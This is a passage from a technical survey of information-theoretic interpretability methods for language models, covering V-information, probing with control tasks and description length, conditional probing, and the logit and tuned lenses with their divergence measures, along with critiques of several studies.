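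The same objection applies to two theorems in the paper, which give lower and upper bounds on the error rate based on the information that all the states together hold about the answer. The theorems concern exact mutual information, and the upper bound applies to the best possible guess from the states, so neither theorem lets us infer a model's error rate from a high HSIC.

The definition of a peak is another reason for caution, because chance alone would produce some peaks. A token counts as a peak if its value exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. About 0.35 percent of random values from a normal distribution would meet this definition, or about 1.8 in 508 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 2.57 peaks in 508 tokens, not far above that rate. The corresponding Llama 8B model averaged 24.54 in 511, far more than a normal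 distribution would produce. Peaks were also weaker in the base models that the reasoning models were trained from.

When Qian and colleagues prevented models from generating thinking tokens, accuracy on mathematics benchmarks dropped substantially, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. This suggests that the thinking tokens matter, but the comparison would be more convincing if the other tokens were equally common, because most tokens in a vocabulary rarely occur in a solution and blocking them changes almost nothing. The block was also incomplete, since models could, for instance, still write "But wait" when they could not begin with "Wait".

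Another experiment passed the state through one layer a second time whenever the model generated a thinking token. This raised the Llama 8B model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, by a relative 20 percent, or at most five more correct answers. The experiment used a fixed list of words as the trigger because computing a state's dependence on the correct answer requires already having that answer. Both experiments therefore test whether the words are useful and leave open whether HSIC picks out the states that matter.

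## Information that a limited predictor can use

The layers of a transformer cannot add exact information about the text to a state that already determines its whole context, but they can make that information easier to use. V-information measures how much a state improves the predictions of a specified, limited set of predictors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined it using a version of entropy that allows only those predictors.

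### Two losses and their difference

Xu and colleagues call the set of allowed predictors the predictive family and write it V, which stood for the vocabulary in earlier formulas. Each member f takes either a value x or a blank input ∅ and returns a probability distribution over Y. One such family is the linear classifiers, which multiply the state by a matrix, add a constant for each label and apply a softmax.

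The family has a lowest average loss with the input and a lowest average loss without it:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)].

V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family must also include predictors that ignore the input. If any member returns a distribution P for some input, one must return P for every input, including the blank one. Linear classifiers meet this condition because setting the matrix to zero leaves only the constants. Under this condition, seeing X can never raise the lowest loss, so V-information is never negative. A model's own readout, applied to a middle layer without retraining, is a family with one member and fails the condition, so its loss can exceed the entropy of the tokens it predicts.

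If V contains every possible function, the two losses are Shannon entropies and V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, V-information and mutual information can differ completely. Suppose a state consists of two independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or. The state determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than guessing, so the linear V-information is 0. If the next layer computes the exclusive-or and stores it in one coordinate, the linear V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

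Adding predictors to the family can lower each loss but never raise it. If the family includes every constant prediction, as linear classifiers do, H_V(Y) already equals the entropy of Y, so only the loss for predictions that use X can fall. V-information therefore rises or stays the same as the family grows, and mutual information is its upper limit.

For numerical targets, Xu and colleagues consider predictors that return a Gaussian of fixed width whose mean is a linear function of the input. The V-information is then R² times the total variance of the target. The R² values from the belief-state experiments are therefore V-information divided by the target's total variance.

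### Encrypted messages

Xu and colleagues explain the difference from mutual information with RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a private key can feasibly decrypt. An encrypted message still determines the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could find it. Both versions therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. If X is the encrypted text, t is decryption and V is a family of ordinary text classifiers, then

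I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

Decrypting a message can increase its usable information, although the data processing inequality rules out such an increase in mutual information. The increase is possible only because V, the set of functions the predictor can use, lacks one that decrypts the message and then classifies it. Rotating a hidden state leaves its linear V-information unchanged because a linear classifier can undo the rotation, but a feed-forward layer can change it because a linear classifier cannot reproduce what the layer computes.

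V-information also depends on direction. In public-key encryption, a fast program can use the public key to compute the encrypted text from the original, but nobody knows a fast program that does the reverse with the same key. If V contains all fast programs, the V-information is high from the original to the encrypted text and close to zero the other way. For a hidden state, I_V(hₜ→Xₜ₊₁) describes how well the state predicts the next token. Measuring the opposite direction would require a family that predicts whole vectors.

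### Estimating it from samples

To estimate V-information, Xu and colleagues replace both expected losses with averages over N samples and minimise those. If every log-probability that the family assigns lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|Î_V − I_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family's losses can match random noise on N samples. It typically shrinks as 1/√N. With B = 10 nats, a million samples and 99 percent confidence, the last term is 0.065 nats.

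The limit of about 2 ln N nats on guaranteed lower bounds for Shannon information does not apply to V-information. That limit arises because samples cannot rule out a regularity that nobody has found, and V-information leaves out every regularity that the family cannot use. The guarantee weakens as the family grows, and if the family can fit any N samples, R_N does not shrink at all. The guarantee also depends on the bound B, which keeps a rare, confidently wrong prediction from dominating the average. In practice, enforcing B means limiting the size of a classifier's weights.

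*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary probing already estimates V-information. The type of probe sets the family of predictors, training searches for the best member of that family, and the loss on new data estimates H_V(Y|h). Subtracting that loss from the entropy of the labels gives an estimate of the V-information. The estimate tends to be too low because training on limited data rarely finds the best member.

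We can use the loss of Kim's linear probes to estimate the linear V-information about the previous token. That token's entropy is the same at every layer, so the rise in loss between layers 10 and 12 means that the estimate fell by 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits, although the mutual information did not change.

### The case for the strongest probe

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task from its training data instead of revealing what the state encodes. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, which assigns each word a random tag that a probe can learn only by memorising it. They favoured probes with high selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control.

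Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite choice. If T is the label, R the state and q the probe's prediction, then

probe loss = H(T|R) + E[D(p(·|R)‖q(·|R))].

H(T) minus the probe's loss is therefore a lower bound on I(T;R). A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, however complex the probe is. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information in the state.

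The same paper proves a result that makes the exact quantity much less interesting. If different sentences always give different states, then

I(T; states) = I(T; sentence).

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for decoder-only transformers. Under this assumption, a perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about properties such as parts of speech, but it would not measure anything about the network.

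To measure what context contributes, Pimentel and colleagues define the gain

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)),

where the function c reduces the state to the word it belongs to. They estimate it as the loss of a probe that sees only the word minus the loss of a probe that sees the state. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages, and trained 50 probes for each estimate. In English, part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The loss was 0.39 bit with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16. Only five languages showed a positive gain. In Turkish, fastText did better, with a loss of 0.23 bit compared with 0.36, so the estimated gain was −0.13.

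The exact gain cannot be negative, because the BERT state determines the word. Even the best of 50 probes therefore missed the exact value in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data and conclude that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction", which they do not attempt. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that random labels and altered representations work equally well as controls, as long as the control is randomised.

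### Counting the effort of extraction

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob needs the same probe to decode them, so the total includes the bits needed to describe the probe.

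One version, the variational code, pays for the probe's weights θ directly:

L = D(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|hᵢ)], with θ drawn from β.

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The divergence is small if many different weights work about equally well, because Alice then does not have to specify them precisely.

The other version, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat:

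L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | states, probe trained on earlier blocks).

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally likely values. With one set of states, a probe guesses the first 100 labels at 1 bit each and then needs 0.1 bit for each later label, so the total is 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits. With another set, the probe guesses the first 500 labels before it reaches 0.1 bit each, so the total is 500 + 500 × 0.1 = 550 bits. The final loss is the same, but the probe needs more labels to reach it with the second set.

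Voita and Titov probed ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, for the part of speech of 950,000 words. They compared the 45 real tags with a control task of random ones. Code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word only) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
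| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags need a code more than five times as long. The online code gave similar results. Code length was stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy was not. The random tags depend only on the word, so the increase in their code length at higher layers also shows that the word becomes harder to extract there.

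Description length depends on how many labels Alice sends. In the example with 1,000 labels, the second set of states requires 360 more bits than the first. With a million labels, the difference would still be 360 bits, but out of a total of about 100,000. As the data grow, the number of bits per label approaches H_V(Y|h), provided that training finds the family's best member, and the contribution of effort to that number shrinks toward zero. Hewitt and colleagues add that the method still requires choosing a type of probe.

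### Measuring what a layer adds

Hewitt and colleagues reply to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They keep the family limited and measure what a state adds to a baseline B, such as the word's input embedding:

I_V(h→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,h).

One probe receives only the baseline B, and another receives both B and the state h. The usual practice is instead to train one probe on h and another on B, then subtract the second result from the first, which estimates I_V(h→Y) − I_V(B→Y).

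The two formulas can give different results. Suppose a label consists of two independent fair bits, the baseline reveals only the first to a linear probe, and the state reveals only the second. Subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0, as if the state added nothing. Conditional probing gives 1 bit, because the state supplies the bit missing from the baseline.

With exact mutual information, subtracting the baseline's information gives the same result as conditioning on the baseline whenever the state determines the baseline. This is why Pimentel and colleagues could write their gain as conditional information. With a limited family of probes, the two results can differ because the state may encode the word in a form that the probe cannot read. Conditional V-information avoids the penalty that subtraction then applies to the layer's score, and its exact value cannot be negative.

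On ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bit of part-of-speech information at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the word itself becoming harder to read from the hidden state. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, a larger share of the decline remained. The estimate fell from 0.99 to 0.81 bit with subtraction and from 1.00 to 0.87 bit with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, part-of-speech information not available from the input embedding also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested.

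Pimentel and colleagues are right that the strongest probe gives the best lower bound on mutual information. But the exact mutual information is the same at every layer after the first, so it can't be used to rank layers. Comparing layers requires a fixed family of probes, and switching to a stronger family changes the quantity being measured instead of improving the estimate. Description length is most useful when labels are scarce. Conditional probing is most useful when an obvious source, such as the word itself, already explains much of the label.

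### Floors and ceilings

A probe score is also hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the target was in the first place. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies. The results differ because of measurement noise, whose size the model is given, and real variation between studies, which it has to infer. The probe's target was the combined precision of the studies, which depends on both. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the share recovered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, even though the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, because the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose only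 from 0.01 to 0.09. Conditional probing alone would have misleadingly suggested that the representation had deteriorated, because its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 along with the information available in the data.

Garg also computed floors for four published studies of language models, using only surface features such as short character and word sequences. For the board game Othello, the floor used which player had placed each disc but ignored the rule that flips discs to the other colour. Some of the results were as follows:

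| Target of the probe | Measure | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of New York City places, Llama 2 70B | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, trained on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

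The third and fourth rows are good evidence that the states encode something beyond the surface of the input. The results for coordinates of places worldwide are also good evidence, because the probes recovered 63 to 77 percent of the gap remaining above the floor R² of 0.61. The last row is inconclusive because the conversations were written to reveal the user's attributes.

A probe can score below the floor even when the hidden state contains the information. Garg's floors come from the best of several linear and nonlinear methods, whereas the Othello probe in the second row was linear. The comparison in that row therefore depends on both what the state contains and what each family of methods can extract. A nonlinear probe on the same target recovered 45 percent of the gap.

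### From hidden states to output scores

People outside a company can often see the highest of the token scores that a model's readout produces. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information about the input survives in them. They studied three models that accept images as well as text. Each model received a picture of simple objects and a question such as whether it contained a blue cylinder, to be answered in one word. Linear probes then tried to recover details of the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B the results were as follows:

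| Input to the probe | Accuracy for the object's colour | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 scores ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| As many scores as layers (30 to 40) | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many scores | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| No information | 0.12 | 2.00 |

A few dozen scores were enough to recover the object's colour almost as well as from the best hidden state, but counting the other objects took hundreds. In a simulation of a commercial service that shows only the 20 highest scores for each answer, colour accuracy fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, still well above chance.

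Chance accuracy is too low a baseline for colour, because the question sometimes names the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties mentioned in the question from the unmentioned ones. Probes recovered the mentioned properties more accurately, but they also recovered the unmentioned ones with high accuracy from half as many scores as the model has layers.

Each score is the product of the normalised last state with one row of the readout matrix, so a linear probe on 36 scores is a linear probe on that state, restricted to at most 36 directions. The scores could contain much more information than such a probe can recover, since even two unrounded numbers can in principle distinguish every picture. The experiment shows that details irrelevant to the answer lie in directions that affect the scores of likely tokens, but not that these details change the answer. Fedzechkina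 and colleagues note that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role in the model's output.

### One state as a predictor of another

Usable information can also compare two representations, such as the states of two layers. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define the similarity from Z₁ to Z₂ as

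S(Z₁→Z₂) = 1 − (lowest squared error in predicting Z₂ from Z₁) / (variance of Z₂),

where the minimum covers a chosen family of maps. This is again an R². Because one state may predict another better than the reverse, they take the lower of the two directions as the overall score.

One study made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. Measured similarity always rose when the family of allowed maps between layers grew from rotations to rotations with rescaling, and then to all linear maps with an added constant. Two layers can therefore look different under one family and nearly identical under a larger one.

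They also compared their score with three standard measures of similarity: CKA, which is HSIC rescaled to lie between 0 and 1; RSA, which compares distances between examples; and SVCCA, which keeps only the main directions of each representation. Across layers of simple feed-forward networks, the score for rotations with rescaling accounted for 94 percent of the variation in CKA, 91 percent in RSA, and only 65 percent in SVCCA. CKA and RSA can therefore serve as rough substitutes for a measure of what a rotation and a change of scale can predict, at least in networks of this kind. The experiments included no transformers or language models.

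The paper moves from usable information to squared error by assuming, without testing it, that the family can also predict Z₂ perfectly from the original input. The similarity equals conditional V-information only under this assumption, and a family of linear maps usually cannot reproduce a deep network. Squared error also gives most weight to the directions in which states vary most. In OLMo2 7B, removing the ten directions with the most variation barely changed accuracy on science questions, so states could have a high similarity score and still differ in ways that matter for a task.

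### Recovering tokens

Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, use Fano's inequality to turn a decoder's accuracy into bits. If a decoder recovers a share P of the tokens from the states E, and the vocabulary has K tokens, their bound is

average I(token;E) ≥ P log₂(K − 1) − H_b(P),

where H_b(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability P.

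The bound assumes that all tokens are equally common. For a decoder that recovers 85 percent of tokens from a vocabulary of K = 50,000, the formula gives 12.7 bits per token. But if each token of real text has an entropy of 10 bits, ignoring context, a state cannot hold more than 10 bits about it, so the bound is invalid. Replacing log₂ K with the actual entropy gives a valid bound of 7.05 bits.

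For a whole sentence S of n tokens, Wang and colleagues derive

I(S;E) ≥ Σ I(tᵢ;E) + H(S) − Σ H(tᵢ).

The last two terms correct for overlap, because tokens in a sentence partly predict one another. If a 100-token text has an entropy of 300 bits, the bound is 705 + 300 − 1,000 = 5 bits. The exact information about the text in a decoder-only model's states is almost surely 300 bits.

The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing how easily a linear decoder can recover tokens across models and layers. Wang and colleagues trained one decoder per model on encyclopedia text and tested it on other kinds of text. They measured recovery with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. On news, RoBERTa-large scored 0.88 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.89. Five decoder-only models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, scored between 0.71 and 0.82. In OPT-2.7B, a decoder-only model, recovery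 rose sharply from the lowest layer, peaked in the middle and then declined. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model first enhancing and then losing information about its input.

The rise cannot be a gain in information about the current token, because the input embedding already determines that token. The comparison between model types is also uneven, because RoBERTa and DistilBERT were trained to predict the token at each masked position, while decoder-only models were trained to predict the next token. The masked objective favours keeping a position's own token easy to decode from its hidden state, whether or not the model represents the text's meaning better.

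Wang and colleagues tried to test the link with understanding by fine-tuning models to make tokens easier to recover. OPT-2.7B's accuracy at classifying news rose from 70.6 to 76.0 percent, and other models and tasks also improved. They compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training text rather than the recovery objective.

### Available information and used information

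A probe can succeed with information that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose one coordinate of the last state records the previous token, but the readout gives that coordinate a weight of zero. A probe could read the previous token perfectly, even though changing the coordinate would not alter any prediction. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes, as Mohammadpour and Franke did with the beliefs in their small transformers.

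Guerner and colleagues test whether a model uses a concept C, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, by splitting the last hidden state into two parts. One part lies in a small subspace meant to hold the concept, and the other, H⊥, is at right angles to that subspace. A natural test is to remove the first part and measure how much information about C remains in H⊥.

Correlations in text can make this test misleading. In one example, a corpus uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, and 70 percent of the verbs are singular. Even if the subspace is exactly right, the rest of the state still records which verb is coming, and the verb reveals its number. The rest of the state therefore still contains all 0.88 bit of information about number, and removing that information would mean erasing the verb as well.

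Guerner and colleagues therefore remove the correlation by taking the concept part from one context and the remainder from another, chosen independently. They add the two parts, apply the model's own readout, and calculate how much information each part carries about whether the predicted verb is singular or plural. Because the prediction comes from this readout and not from a separate probe, the calculation counts only information that influences the model's output.

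For GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B, the subspace for English verb number had a single dimension. By this measure, removing it eliminated 78 percent of the information about number in GPT-2 and 76 percent in Llama 2, while information about which word comes next, given its number, hardly changed. Keeping only that dimension preserved 52 percent of the information about number in GPT-2 and 55 percent in Llama 2. In GPT-2, the dimension alone (52 percent) and the rest of the hidden state alone (22 percent) therefore account for 74 percent of the original information. The remaining 26 percent may depend on both parts together, as the output of an exclusive-or depends on both inputs, or may have disappeared because the combined states never occur in real text.

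Setting the one dimension to a chosen value also controlled whether the two models produced singular or plural verbs. For grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, removing the corresponding dimension eliminated only 57 percent of the information, keeping only that dimension preserved 34 percent, and setting its value did not control the gender of the output. The model may encode gender nonlinearly, or the method for finding the subspace may have picked up correlated features. Guerner and colleagues could not tell which, so the failure does not show that the model ignores gender. Their intervention also acts only on the last state, so it tests what the readout uses, not what later positions use from the layers below.

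## Divergence between the predictions of successive layers

A model's readout normally receives only the last layer's hidden state, but the hidden states of all layers have the same number of coordinates, so researchers can apply the readout to any of them. This gives a next-token distribution for each layer, and researchers can measure how far each distribution is from the model's final prediction.

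### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, called this method the logit lens, because logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If W is the readout matrix, the distribution at layer l is

qˡ = softmax(W · norm(hˡ)).

The last state is hˡ plus the corrections that later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets those corrections to zero. Its output is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

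In a 48-layer GPT-2 model, the distributions moved gradually toward the final one and were often close to it long before the end. But in a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last layers. The model must have kept the word until then in a form that the lens did not reveal. nostalgebraist noted that a network could rotate its states at every layer and still compute the same output, in which case the lens would produce nonsense.

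The lens worked badly on several later models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current token instead of a plausible next one. The lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of context. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction over a large sample of text diverged from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The average divergence per token cannot be smaller than the divergence between the averages, so this constant preference accounts for at least 4 bits of the per-token divergence in those layers.

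The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, applies a trained affine map before the readout:

qˡ = softmax(W · norm(Aₗhˡ + bₗ)).

The vector bₗ stands in for the average of the omitted corrections, and the matrix Aₗ converts the coordinates of layer l into those the readout uses. With the model frozen, training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the average KL divergence from the final prediction to qˡ. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next token, the lens cannot reduce this loss by learning facts about language that the model has not learned. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in all the model families tested.

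### Measuring the difference between two predictions

Suppose the final prediction over three tokens is p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and an intermediate layer gives q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The usual measures have these values:

| Measure | Formula | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from final to intermediate | D(p‖q) | 0.53 |
| KL divergence from intermediate to final | D(q‖p) | 0.75 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½D(p‖m) + ½D(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 | 0.15 |
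| Entropy of the intermediate prediction | H(q) | 1.49 (final: 0.57) |
| Loss if the first token comes next | −log₂ q(x) | 1.00 (final: 0.15) |

D(p‖q) weights each token by its final probability, so it is large when a layer gives too little probability to tokens that are likely in the final prediction. D(q‖p) weights each token by its intermediate probability, so it is large when a layer gives too much probability to tokens that are unlikely in the final prediction. If a layer gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the final prediction gives it one millionth, that token adds 1.7 bits to D(q‖p) and almost nothing to D(p‖q). A tuned lens is trained to minimise D(p‖q). *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applied both lenses to protein sequence models, also reports D(p‖q), along with the overlap between the top-ranked tokens.

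The direction of the divergence can change the result. In GPT-2, D(p‖q) was very large for the input embedding and dropped abruptly after the first layer, which looked as if the network discarded its input at once. But the embedding, read through the lens, gives nearly all the probability to the current token, and D(p‖q) heavily penalises giving almost none to the plausible next tokens. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input's distribution instead, at the suggestion of two readers, the jump was far smaller.

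KL divergences between successive layers also do not add up to the divergence between the first and the last. For example, an early layer might assign two tokens probabilities of (0.1, 0.9), a middle layer (0.25, 0.75) and the final layer (0.5, 0.5). With the later layer's distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence, the two steps are 0.13 and 0.21 bits, but the divergence between the early and final layers is 0.74 bits.

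The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, and its square root is a true distance, so it is better suited to comparing neighbouring layers. It equals the mutual information between a fair coin toss and a token drawn from p or q according to the result, which is 0.15 bits for this p and q. Because a fair coin toss has only 1 bit of entropy, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, so it hardly distinguishes a bad prediction from a very bad one.

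Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, whether or not it is right. If the final prediction is p = (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and an intermediate prediction is q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy of q is only 0.16 bits, but D(p‖q) is 5.7 bits.

The loss on the true next token can fall while the divergence from the final prediction rises, because the final prediction may be wrong. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing mislabelled examples of a task. Accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the last one.

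### Three phases of prediction

In 2026 Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens of text. For each layer they found the directions in which the lens corrects the state most strongly, and they compared these directions between successive layers. The similarity rose through the first layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the end, which they interpret as three phases. They also recorded how often each lens ranked the final token first:

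| Phase | Average share of layers | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | Rises to about 35% | About 1% |
| Second | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Third | 21% | Rises further | 30–50% |

In their account, the first phase assembles a set of candidates, the second raises one above the others, and the third puts that candidate into a form that the readout can use. The layers' corrections also become up to ten times as long near the end. The logit lens leaves out these corrections, which helps explain why it works so poorly before the last phase. A trained map can often read the result much earlier, so a logit-lens profile that falls sharply over the last fifth of the network does not show that the prediction forms late.

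The boundaries between the phases are less certain than the overall trend. The procedure identifies one bend in each half of the similarity curve, so it always produces three phases. The share of correct first choices rises smoothly across both boundaries, which suggests that the boundaries mark changes in the geometry of the lenses more than separate stages of prediction. Lombardo and colleagues describe their interpretation as correlational.

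The comparison of model sizes does not depend much on the exact boundaries. Among Qwen2.5 models, the middle phase was about 0.9 layers longer for each additional layer of depth. Among OLMo2 models, it was about 0.6 layers longer. Deeper models therefore seem to use their extra layers mostly to choose among candidates. This agrees with earlier work, summarised in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which concluded that deeper models do not use their additional layers for more complex computation.

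### Early guesses and common tokens

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used tuned lenses to examine which tokens early layers predict in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, given Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At layer 1, the lenses already ranked the model's final prediction first at about 20 percent of positions according to one part of the paper, and 28 to 33 percent according to another. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time at layer 1, compared with 33 percent at the last layer. Later layers overturned about 80 percent of those early predictions.

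They conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as context arrives, but the lens could produce this pattern even if the early layers make no guesses. When its input contains no useful information, the lens that minimises D(p‖q) outputs the average of all final predictions. It therefore ranks the same common token first every time, even if that token has a probability of only a few percent. Any state that an affine map cannot decode well will produce a similar result.

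Gupta and colleagues tested the tuned lens for bias by reducing the weight of "the" in training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. They also found that the lens gives common tokens about the right average probability at every layer. This rules out an inflated probability for common tokens, but not the simpler explanation that the lens gets the average right while ranking tokens in nearly the same order for every context. In early layers, the logit lens mostly ranked rare tokens first, so the apparent guesses depend on the choice of lens.

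The same default affects their estimates of when the model settles on a token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. This gap overstates the difference in computation, because a common word can reach the top rank early when the lens is biased towards it in any context.

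The results for facts are harder to explain this way. When Pythia-6.9B correctly completed a fact with a three-token answer, the first token became the model's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Each later token is easier to predict because the context already includes the earlier ones. For example, "City" is easier to predict after "New York".

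### Entropy from layer to layer

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, computed the entropy of the logit-lens prediction at every layer of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They describe layers that raise the entropy as adding candidates for the next token, and layers that lower it as removing candidates. To check this, they counted how many of the most probable tokens are needed to reach 60 percent of the probability. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in this count had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy. Both quantities come from the same distribution, so the check confirms that entropy tracks the number of candidates in the lens's output but cannot show that the model uses those candidates in its computation.

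The entropy profiles differed between model families. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. When Ali and colleagues rescaled the profiles to the same depth, large and small models of the same family had similar curves. Not every family therefore fits the common description, repeated in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), that entropy is high in early layers and drops sharply in later ones. Llama's low initial entropy is not evidence of early certainty about the next token, because the logit lens is least reliable in those layers and may assign high probability to an irrelevant token.

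Ali and colleagues also skipped selected layers while the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers that raised entropy did more damage than skipping layers that lowered it; the fourth showed the reverse. In Llama, the largest rise probably comes early, where entropy rises from its initial low stage to the plateau, and removing an early layer changes the input of every later one. The control skipped random layers at any depth, so it cannot separate the effect of raising entropy from the effect of being early, as a control that skipped other layers at a similar depth could.

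Entropy profiles can be useful even if they do not describe what a model believes. For example, Ali and colleagues could tell from them whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or naming its subject. *TriLens* (2026) uses the profiles to detect false statements by language models, along with the entropies obtained by applying the lens to the attention and feed-forward corrections. For detection, the profiles only have to differ between true and false answers.

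### Divergence as usable information

For a tuned lens, the divergence is exactly related to V-information. The predictor family contains the functions softmax(W · norm(Ah + b)) for all A and b. Setting A to zero gives predictions that ignore the state h, so the V-information cannot be negative.

Let X̂ be a token sampled from the model's final prediction. The loss of a lens on X̂ is D(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, averaged over contexts. That entropy is the same for every layer and every lens, so it cancels when we subtract one loss from another:

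I_V(hₜˡ→X̂) = K₀ − Kₗ.

Kₗ is the lowest average divergence that any lens in the family achieves at layer l, and K₀ is the lowest that any constant prediction achieves. Since K₀ does not depend on the layer, the drop in Kₗ from one layer to the next equals the gain in usable information about the model's own prediction. If the readout can produce the average prediction exactly, K₀ equals the mutual information I(Cₜ;X̂) between the context and the model's prediction.

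In the earlier example of two equally likely contexts with predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), K₀ is 0.531 bits. If the best lens at some layer gives (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), its divergence from the original predictions is 0.168 bits, so the layer has 0.363 bits of usable information. The other 0.168 bits may also be in the state, in a form that no lens in the family can decode.

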